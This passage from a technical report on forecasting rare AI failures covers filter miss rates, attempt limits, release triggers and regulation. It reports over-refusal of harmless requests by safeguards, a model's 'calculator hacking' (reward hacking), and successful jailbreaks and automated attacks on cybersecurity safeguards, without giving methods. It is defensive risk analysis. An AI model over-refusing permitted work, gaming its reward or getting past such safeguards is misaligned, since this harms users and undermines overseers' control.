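Parulekar and Liu saw a similar reversal when they compared their splitting method with the activation extrapolation Wu and Hilton had tested. At α = 1.5, their method did better on two of three models and about equally well on the third. At α = 2, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. The models had only one to four layers, so the results don't show which method would be better for a commercial model.

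The suggested values of α are 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing ordinary products, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The highest settings can favor useless forecasts. At α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for an estimate half the true rate. A method that always forecast a 100% failure rate would therefore score better than one that always forecast a third of the true rate. Also reporting the score at α = 1.5 would expose this problem.

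The value of α also affects what an uncertain forecaster should report. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1 or 10 in a million. The estimate with the lowest expected penalty is 3.2 in a million at α = 1.5, 5.5 at α = 2 and 9.2 at α = 3. Parulekar and Liu's claim that their weighting gives no incentive to misreport a rate holds only if the forecaster knows the true rate. Whoever sets up the comparison should therefore announce α before anyone submits a forecast.

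Any such score needs a reliable true rate to compare with. The rarest events in Parulekar and Liu's benchmark have rates near 1 in a billion, so 4.3 billion samples contained only about four cases, and the "true" rate has a relative standard error of about 48%.

### A procedure for checking a forecast

A provider can check most of these problems with data it already has or will collect after release:

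1. **Set the rules first.** Before looking at the results, write down the event, the judge, the number of top scores to fit and the error that would count as failure. Zhou also fixed a minimum sample size and a limit on how far the tail index could move when the threshold changed slightly.

2. **Forecast a larger sample with a known answer.** From 100,000 scored queries, fit the line to 1,000 and forecast the worst of the other 99,000. The tenth-highest score among the 99,000 is roughly what to expect as the highest of 9,900, so the same sample can check forecasts for several sizes. Then repeat the test with whole kinds of query held out, and with older queries used to forecast newer ones.

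3. **Report a range.** Repeat the second step with different sets of 1,000 queries and record the errors. If the true value is between a fifth of the forecast and eight times the forecast in 90% of trials, a forecast of 1% becomes a range of 0.2% to 8%. This range will be too narrow if the same few queries are the worst in every trial. Anthropic reduced this problem by using separate test and deployment sets where it had enough queries. The range also applies only to deployments about 99 times the size of the test, and it doesn't cover faulty updates or new uses.

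4. **Compare the forecast with real use.** After release, use the same judge and the same definition of the event. Look at the daily counts as well as the total.

5. **Find the cause of a miss, then revise.** Check whether the queries, the software or the judge changed before refitting the line. Keep every forecast on record, including the bad ones. If ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time have done so in only six of ten independent forecasts, they are almost certainly too narrow, since a record that poor would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

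## Choosing safeguards from a tail estimate

Once a provider has a failure rate and an exposure, it can calculate how many failures will still reach users under each safeguard:

expected failures that get through = exposure × failure rate × share of failures the safeguard misses

Suppose a model handles 100 million relevant queries a year and fails on 1 in a million of them. Without a safeguard, the provider should expect 100 failures a year. The provider might add a filter, usually a smaller model (a classifier or monitor) that checks queries and replies and blocks the ones it judges harmful. A filter that catches 95% of failures would reduce the expected number to 5 a year.

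If one failure would be a disaster, the provider needs to know the probability of at least one failure. If failures are independent, this probability is 1 − e^(−expected number of failures).

| Share of failures caught | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

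The 95% filter prevents most of the failures but hardly changes the chance of having at least one. To reduce that chance to 1% a year, a filter would have to catch 99.99% of failures.

It is also hard to show that a filter is that good. By the 3/m rule, it would have to catch every one of 30,000 harmful outputs in a test. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, the model would have to answer 30 billion ordinary queries to produce that many. The provider therefore has to use failures from adversarial testing or from a less safe version of the model, which may be easier to catch than failures in real use. A provider that needs such a low risk will usually have to lower the failure rate or the exposure as well.

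### Safeguards that miss the same outputs

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of failures. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.25%, which would leave 0.25 failures a year out of 100. But this is right only if the second filter is as good at catching the failures that the first one missed as it is at catching the rest. If both filters miss the same outputs, the second adds nothing, and 5 failures a year still get through. The correct formula is:

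joint miss rate = share the first filter misses × share of those that the second also misses

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that the difference can be large. OpenAI tested its monitoring of prompts and of the model's replies on difficult examples of biological and cybersecurity misuse:

| Domain | Missed in prompts | Missed in replies | Product of the two | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
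| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

OpenAI doesn't define the overall figure. If a case counts as caught when either check flags it, the joint miss rate in both domains is about four times the product of the two checks' separate miss rates. In cybersecurity, the prompt check catches 75% of all cases but only about 4% of those the reply check misses.

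Filters can miss the same outputs because they learned from similar examples, or because some requests are hard for any filter to interpret. Similarly, a disguised request that gets past the model's refusals may also get past a filter, so the filter's catch rate on all harmful requests can be higher than its catch rate on those the model fails to refuse. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike. This is sensible, but how well it works has to be tested.

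To measure the joint miss rate, a provider can:

1. Collect harmful outputs that the model produced despite its safety training.
2. Run every filter on every output, recording the verdicts without blocking anything. If the first filter blocked an output, the provider would never learn whether the second would have caught it.
3. Count the outputs that all the filters missed, separately for each kind of harm.

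With 1,000 outputs and a joint miss rate of 5.2%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. If the true rate were 0.25%, the same test would find only two or three misses, too few for a precise estimate.

Filters can also work in sequence. At OpenAI, a fast classifier selects conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model then decides which replies to block. A harmful reply gets through if either stage misses it, so adding the second stage lowers the share of failures caught. If the first stage catches 98% of failures and the second catches 97% of those, the system catches about 95%. The sequence costs less to run because the slower model reads only a small part of the traffic.

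### What filters catch and what they cost

Outside testers have measured how OpenAI's safeguards perform as a whole. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether they refuse risky biology requests and allow harmless ones. OpenAI gives the results for two models:

| Model | Risky requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

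GPT-6 Astra let through about half as many risky requests but refused almost five times as many harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the best models in this test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. SecureBio also found that the replies safeguards let through can vary greatly in risk, so 17.1% isn't the share of requests that led to dangerous help.

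When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate affects many people. The number of harmless queries blocked for each failure caught is approximately:

false-alarm rate / (failure rate × share of failures caught)

If the 95% filter also blocks 1% of harmless queries, it will block a million of them a year to catch 95 failures, or about 10,500 for each failure caught. That would be absurd if the failures were rude replies, but it might be acceptable if they were help with a biological weapon.

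A safeguard's average false-alarm rate can be low even when the rate for one group of users is high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but on 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms for the same protection, but they need more computing power.

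Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the same problem after its release in June 2026. When its safeguards block a request, they can send it to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted blocked requests as failures instead of using the second model's answers, the overall score hardly changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. Passing a blocked request to another model makes each false alarm less disruptive to the user but doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

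Filters also use compute and add delays. OpenAI says that checking GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour takes significant compute. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the company's open reasoning-based filter can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate.

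### Comparing the options

Each kind of safeguard changes a different part of the calculation:

| Safeguard | What it lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Failure rate | Development time and more refusals of harmless requests |
| Filter | Share of failures that get through | Wrongly blocked queries and computing power |
| Attempt limit or account ban | Number of attempts per person, N | Wrongly restricted users |
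| Staged release or restricted access | Exposure | Users who must wait or apply |
| Rapid response | Time during which a known fault can cause harm | Staff on call and hurried fixes |

Retraining can greatly reduce unsafe replies. On OpenAI's severe biology prompts, the share of unsafe replies fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra, while refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. If the failure rate in ordinary use fell by the same factor, 100 expected failures would become about 3.5. But these prompts are deliberately difficult, so the improvement in ordinary use could be quite different. The provider also has to retest its filters, because the remaining failures may be harder to catch.

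Restricted access lowers exposure by limiting who can use a model or some of its abilities. OpenAI offers its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only to trusted organisations (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic releases one model in two forms. Everyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

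If only vetted organisations had access and they sent 1 million of the 100 million queries, the expected number of failures would fall from 100 to 1 at the same failure rate. But their failure rate could be higher, because specialists ask more difficult and sensitive questions. The provider should estimate that rate separately and allow for the lower chance that a vetted researcher will misuse a harmful answer.

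Rapid response matters most when someone discovers a jailbreak that others can reuse. If it produces 50 harmful replies a day, fixing it after 2 days instead of 30 prevents 1,400 of them. Both periods are counted from when people begin using the jailbreak, which may be long before the provider hears of it.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, it found widely reusable cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones with more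 testing.

Anthropic has proposed deciding how quickly to respond to a jailbreak by scoring it on four criteria, which roughly match parts of the risk calculation: how much it adds to what an attacker can already do (severity), how many tasks it works for (the range of requests affected), how much effort an attack takes (the chance of success per attempt), and how easily others can find it (exposure).

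### Working out an attempt limit

A filter that performs well on single requests may still fail against people who keep trying. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task when testers did not try to evade them, but that persistent automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time.

The fitted ASR@N curve for method B, from the earlier comparison of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, shows what an attempt limit can add. Suppose 1,000 people each want one harmful answer and will try up to 1,000 times. This table gives the share who would succeed:

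| Filter | Up to 1,000 attempts | Limit of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| Catches 95% of harmful replies | 71% | 7% |

The filter alone only reduces the number of people who succeed from 900 to about 710. Each harmful reply has a 1 in 20 chance of getting through, so 1,000 attempts with the filter give about the same chance of success as 50 without it. The limit alone lets 500 people succeed. Together, the two safeguards reduce the number to about 70, because people run out of attempts before the filter is likely to miss a harmful reply.

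These figures assume that the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each harmful reply. If it always caught the replies to 95% of requests and never caught the others, retrying would help much less, and the filter alone would let only about 45 people succeed. The provider therefore has to test the filter with repeated attempts at each request. OpenAI similarly tests its models without filters, counting a success only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks.

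The limit also has to apply to each person rather than each account. If everyone had five accounts with 10 attempts each, the 7% would rise to 25%. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API can attach a user identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off the whole company.

A limit based on the number of flagged requests can punish people who use the model a lot. Suppose an account is banned after 10 flags and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries. A biologist who sends 1,000 harmless queries would have a 54% chance of being banned. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 1 in 10 million. Even then, related questions may trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so a person should review the account before it is banned.

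OpenAI uses some milder measures before a ban, including extra monitoring and asking the user to apply for trusted access. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so a user who is wrongly flagged loses some answers instead of the whole account.

### When the upper estimate changes the choice

Suppose the provider's central estimate of the failure rate is 1 in a million, but its past forecasts suggest that the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of that to eight times as high. It wants no more than 10 failures a year to get through and can choose between two filters:

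| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless queries blocked a year | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Failures that get through, central estimate | 5 | 1 |
| Failures that get through, upper estimate | 40 | 8 |

Both filters meet the limit at the central estimate, so a provider relying on that estimate would choose filter A, which blocks far fewer harmless queries. At the upper estimate, only filter B meets the limit. For a mild harm, the provider could reasonably start with A and switch to B if failures are more common than expected. For help with a biological weapon, it should choose B.

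Even a provider that cares only about the average number of failures shouldn't rely on the central estimate when the range around it is lopsided. If the true rate were equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 8 in a million, the average would be 3.1 in a million, and filter A would let through about 15 failures a year.

The catch rate is uncertain too. If filter A missed 10 of 200 harmful outputs in testing, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 2.4% to 9%. If the failure forecast and the miss rate were both at the upper end of their ranges, 72 failures would get through. This figure is very cautious, because both estimates would have to be too low at once, but it shows that a small filter test can leave as much doubt as a poor forecast.

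OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it isn't acceptable to wait and see whether a biological threat event occurs before deciding how strong safeguards need to be. Anthropic went further with Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier that cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, but professional biology research still triggered the safeguards.

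It makes sense for a provider to start with a strict safeguard when it can relax the safeguard later but can't undo the harm from a failure. The provider should still set a date to review the safeguard, since it will wrongly block some people in the meantime.

### Triggers during a staged release

A staged release lets the provider revise its estimate before exposure grows. Anthropic suggests using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a live measure of how close a model is to harmful behaviour. It doesn't specify a procedure, but the earlier worked example of the Gumbel-tail method can illustrate one.

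Suppose the provider decides before release that no query should have more than a 3% chance of producing a harmful reply. In that example, the fitted line reaches 3% at about 230,000 queries. At 10,000 relevant queries a day, the provider would reach that total in about 23 days.

Each day, the provider estimates the elicitation probabilities of the new queries by running each one many times offline, then refits the line. Suppose the worst query on the first day has an elicitation probability of 1.5% instead of the forecast 0.6%. A line through this point and the original one at 1,000 queries reaches 3% at about 23,000 queries, so the provider has a little over one day left instead of 22. A real decision should use the ten highest scores and a range of forecasts, because a single maximum varies a lot by chance.

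A useful trigger compares the time left with the time needed to act. If a new filter takes five days to build and test, the provider should stop adding users or withdraw the risky feature once the cautious forecast shows less than five days left. It should set this rule before release, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result.

For less severe harms, the provider can count failures. If a stage covers 1 million queries and the central estimate is 1 failure, the provider could pause the release after four failures. The chance of a needless pause would be about 2%, while a true rate of 8 in a million would trigger a pause 96% of the time. The count should include failures that the filter blocked, because they are also evidence about the model's failure rate.

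For a catastrophic harm, adding safeguards after the first failure is too late. A trigger based on elicitation probabilities can activate them before any user receives a harmful reply, but the forecasts it relies on can have large errors. The provider should therefore set the trigger's threshold well below the level of risk it would find unacceptable.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give access first to a group of testers and then to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A general restriction can greatly hinder legitimate users. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

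### Numerical limits in safety frameworks

Many developers publish frameworks that explain when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These frameworks often set their thresholds by what a model can do. In METR's template for developers, for example, a model poses an unacceptable level of risk if it can carry out cyberattacks like those of a nation state on its own, at no more than the cost of human experts.

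xAI's framework of December 2025 did include numerical rates. xAI (2025) would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries in an internal test. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

A limit of 1 in 20 is easy to check but allows many failures. At that rate, a million restricted queries would produce 50,000 answers. If each attempt at any query had a 5% chance of success, someone who tried 10 times would have about a 40% chance of getting an answer. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limit, pointed out that xAI didn't specify whether the test includes jailbreaks. The limit also doesn't account for exposure, so it would be the same for a thousand restricted queries a year as for a billion.

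In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) bases the decision to accept a risk on risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement of the evidence. That part of the framework gives no numerical rate, but xAI says it will estimate both the probability and the severity of harm.

OpenAI publishes forecast failure rates for some kinds of content, but its decisions also rest on judgement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. It also forecast a rise of 0.02 percentage points in disallowed sexual content, which it judged still met its safety bar because the absolute rate was low. That rise means 20,000 more such replies per 100 million. Whether this is acceptable depends on the severity of the content and the number of replies, and OpenAI gave no numerical limit alongside the forecast.

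## Requesting and judging tail estimates as a regulator

A regulator that wants a numerical failure rate will usually have to ask for it. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI models lets providers report the probability of harm either as a number or in words. The US state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) don't mention a number.

### What current rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Numerical probability of harm |
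|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Allowed, not required |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not mentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 | Not in the bill's published summary |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US Congress | Not in published summaries |
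| MONITOR Act | Announced in the US Senate on December 3, 2026 | Not in published summaries |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026, since revised | Not in published summaries |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Providers that sign the code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can give a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Providers can therefore give the probability as "unlikely", although nobody can later check that word against a count of failures.

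Providers also have to decide how much risk they will accept. For the main systemic risks, they define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers then compare their estimates with these tiers.

The comparison has to include a safety margin, which should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, among other things. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for a provider's past forecasts and their outcomes. If some outcomes were eight times the forecast, the margin should cover at least a factor of eight.

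Before release, the provider sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The provider has to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. It also has to include at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help the office understand the test, but five harmless replies only rule out failure rates above 45%. The office can ask for more, and should when the case for release depends on a failure being rare.

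After release, the provider must monitor the model, for example through user feedback or privacy-preserving analysis of its logs. It must update the report if it has reason to believe its assessment was materially inaccurate, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. The code doesn't specifically require the provider to compare forecast and actual failure rates.

Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

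California's SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the risk must also be foreseeable and material, so one developer could consider a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 material while another ignored anything below 1 in 100.

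SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A published number is easier to test against this rule than a word such as "low", so the rule may discourage some developers from publishing numbers.

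New York's RAISE Act has the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But it also creates an office that can adopt rules to implement the law, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. The office may have some room to specify what a risk assessment should contain. Every three months, large developers will normally have to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

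Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 7, 2026, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports.

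These audits cover compliance with the law's framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. If a developer hasn't promised a numerical failure rate in its framework, an auditor could probably find the developer compliant without seeing one.

Congress hasn't passed any of the three main AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

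The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, which could include a maximum failure rate. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The original version included assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the published summary gives no numerical format for them.

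Anthropic has also drafted a bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. As in California, the draft sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. An evaluator applying this rule would have to decide whether a 1% chance in the next year counts as imminent.

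### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failures. Any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems has to be "extremely improbable", which US and European regulators interpret as happening at most about once in a billion flight hours.

According to European guidance, regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failure in 10 million hours. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

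Engineers calculate the rate of a very rare aircraft failure from the failure rates of the parts, since no manufacturer tests an aircraft for a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. Engineers can measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 from tests and service records, and they understand how seals and pumps wear out.

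The calculation can still be wrong if one event disables several systems. In 1989, fragments from a failed engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10. If a shared cause like this occurs once in 10 million hours, the real rate is about 100 times the calculated one. US and European rules therefore also prohibit designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

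A language model has more in common with an aircraft's software than with its hydraulic pumps. Regulators don't apply the one-in-a-billion calculation to mistakes in that software, because nobody can estimate well enough how often they occur. Instead, regulators expect stricter development and checking for software whose failure would do more harm.

In nuclear power, the equivalent measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage a reactor's fuel. US regulators use 1 in 10,000 per year as a benchmark for existing reactors, although it isn't a strict legal limit. Analysts list the ways an accident could start and estimate how often the safety systems would fail to stop it. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 500, and operators then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10. The frequency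 of core damage from this cause is 1 in 100,000 per year.

Analysts can also compare the benchmark with the record of reactors around the world, which have operated for a total of about 20,000 years. If they had all exactly met the benchmark, about two would have suffered core damage. Five melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone. The benchmark therefore has about the right order of magnitude. But a single tsunami led to three of those meltdowns, and an analysis of one reactor at a time would not show that risk.

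AI developers lack most of this support. They can't calculate a model's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, because they don't know in enough detail how a network produces a harmful reply. They replace their models every few months, so one model's record is limited evidence about the next. People also deliberately search for a model's weak points. Terrorists may attack aircraft and reactors too, but the safety targets for both cover only accidents, not sabotage.

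Providers can run trials at little expense, so they can measure many failure rates directly. They have far less evidence about how often a harmful reply leads to a disaster.

### The dispute over numerical limits for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare two ways of deciding when a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold is defined by what the model can do, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds.

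Anderljung later became a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the EU code, which makes a similar compromise. Its tiers must refer to capabilities, but risk estimates are optional. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) goes further and proposes that developers set an explicit risk tolerance, preferably as a number, and translate it into measurable thresholds for capabilities and safeguards.

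A numerical forecast allows a regulator to compare providers. If two providers call a harm "unlikely", one may mean 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. A number also lets everyone see when a forecast was wrong. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and outsiders know this only because OpenAI published both the predicted and observed rates. If it had forecast only that the behaviour would be "rare", it could have said afterwards that the forecast was right.

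Releasing a model always involves some risk. Without a numerical limit, the provider decides privately how much risk to accept, and may raise that level when a model it wants to release exceeds it. The same concern about accountability led Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups to ask the US Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter doesn't propose numerical limits, but such a standard could include one.

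**The case against numbers.** A precise-looking estimate can hide how little anyone knows. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst might multiply five factors, including how many people want to cause it, how likely they are to get a useful answer, and how likely that answer is to be what lets them succeed. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the result could be up to 243 times too high or too low. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the result would still be uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction.

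In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no record of similar events or tested theory they could use to calculate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Their argument is convincing for extinction but much weaker for harmful replies, because providers can count them.

A limit also gives providers a reason to look for a test they can pass. Suppose a regulator requires a model to complete 3,000 test prompts with no failures, and the model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The model has a 5% chance of passing. If the provider runs the test 14 times with new prompts and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass rises to 51%. The regulator can prevent this by making providers register every test in advance, but providers could still choose easy prompts or a lenient judge.

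Andrew Freedman, head of the AI policy group Fathom, makes a related objection in a statement on Capitol Releases. He argues that fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He would rather have independent verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes, but they would also need some way to measure those outcomes.

The history of nuclear power supports both sides. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave numerical estimates of the risk of reactor accidents. In January 1979, the US nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Two months later, a small leak and mistakes by operators led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study's overall numbers were unreliable, but the work of calculating them had identified small leaks and human error as important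 sources of risk.

Regulators have the strongest case for a numerical limit when the provider or regulator can soon check the estimate against what happens. Within weeks, a provider can check its forecast of how often replies encourage self-harm, so a regulator could reasonably set a maximum rate. Nobody can check a yearly probability of an AI-assisted pandemic this way, so capability thresholds and measured failure rates of the safeguards are a better basis for decisions about that harm. An estimate with a wide range can still help a regulator decide which risks to examine first.

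### What to request

A regulator can ask for these nine items whether or not it sets a numerical limit:

| Item | What the provider should supply |
|---|---|
| Event | The exact output or action that counts as a failure, its severity, and some borderline examples |
| Query distribution | Where the test queries came from, how many different ones there were, and which users, languages and products they leave out |
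| Exposure | The expected number of relevant queries in a stated period, in the same unit as the failure rate, with an allowance for growth |
| Judge error | The judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on this model's outputs, and the number of human-checked outputs used to measure each |
| Method | How the provider got the estimate, the settings it used, and the results of every run, including abandoned ones |
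| Range | An upper and a lower limit for the failure rate and for the yearly number of failures |
| Largest extrapolation tested | The biggest jump from test to deployment for which the provider has compared the method's forecasts with known results |
| Effect of safeguards | Which safeguards were on during the test, what share of failures they miss together, and how they perform against repeated attempts |
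| Comparison after release | The date, sample size and judge for the comparison, and the result that would lead to a pause or a new safeguard |

The largest extrapolation tested is easy to overlook, so the provider should report it next to the ratio of planned exposure to test size. The regulator can then compare the two.

Signatories of the EU code already have to supply some of these items. They have to explain their assumptions about use, describe how they scored their evaluations, and compare the risk with and without their safeguards. The code lists the number of users as a source of systemic risk, so the AI Office has good grounds to ask about exposure. The code also lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation.

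### An invented submission

Suppose a provider sends a regulator this summary:

> We tested the model 10,000 times and found no harmful replies. We expect 100 million relevant queries a year. Our filter also blocks 95% of harmful replies. The risk is therefore very low.

By the 3/m rule, a test of 10,000 replies with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At 100 million queries a year, that allows up to 30,000 harmful replies. This is a bound rather than a forecast, since a perfectly safe model would have given the same test result. But the test isn't enough evidence to call the risk of any serious harm "very low".

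The regulator sends the provider the list of nine items. Its answers could change the upper limit a lot:

| What the provider answers | Upper limit on harmful replies a year |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 tests used different, representative queries and a perfect judge | 30,000 |
| The same, but the judge catches only 75% of harmful replies | 40,000 |
| The tests were 10 replies to each of 1,000 queries, with a perfect judge | Up to 300,000 |

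The last figure is for the worst case, in which some kinds of query always fail. The 3/m rule then applies to the 1,000 different queries, not to the 10,000 replies.

Whether the filter was on during the test matters just as much, and the summary doesn't make this clear. If the filter was off and blocks 95% of failures, the limit falls from 30,000 to 1,500. If it was on, the 30,000 already includes its effect, and applying the 95% reduction would count that effect twice.

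The provider also hasn't specified what counts as a failure, so the regulator can't tell whether 1,500 failures would be a nuisance or a disaster. If the prompts were all in English and written by the provider's staff, none of these limits applies to the real service. Nor has the provider described a method for extrapolating from the test to a year's exposure, which is 10,000 times larger.

The regulator should reject the claim that the risk is very low, without concluding that the model is dangerous, and ask for a test that matches the severity of the harm. If the regulator would accept 1,000 failures a year, the provider needs about 300,000 representative replies without a failure. If it would accept only 10, the provider needs 30 million, and will probably have to combine a smaller test with importance sampling or a stronger safeguard.

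For a mild harm, the provider could collect some of this evidence after release. The service would receive about 274,000 relevant queries a day. If the true rate were at the upper bound of 3 in 10,000, the first day would produce about 82 failures, and a working monitor would quickly reveal them. If the provider checked 300,000 replies and found no failures, the upper bound on failures per year would fall to about 1,000. For a severe harm, the provider should run the extra queries offline before releasing the model, for example by replaying recent conversations, rather than test it on users.

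### What outside auditors can check

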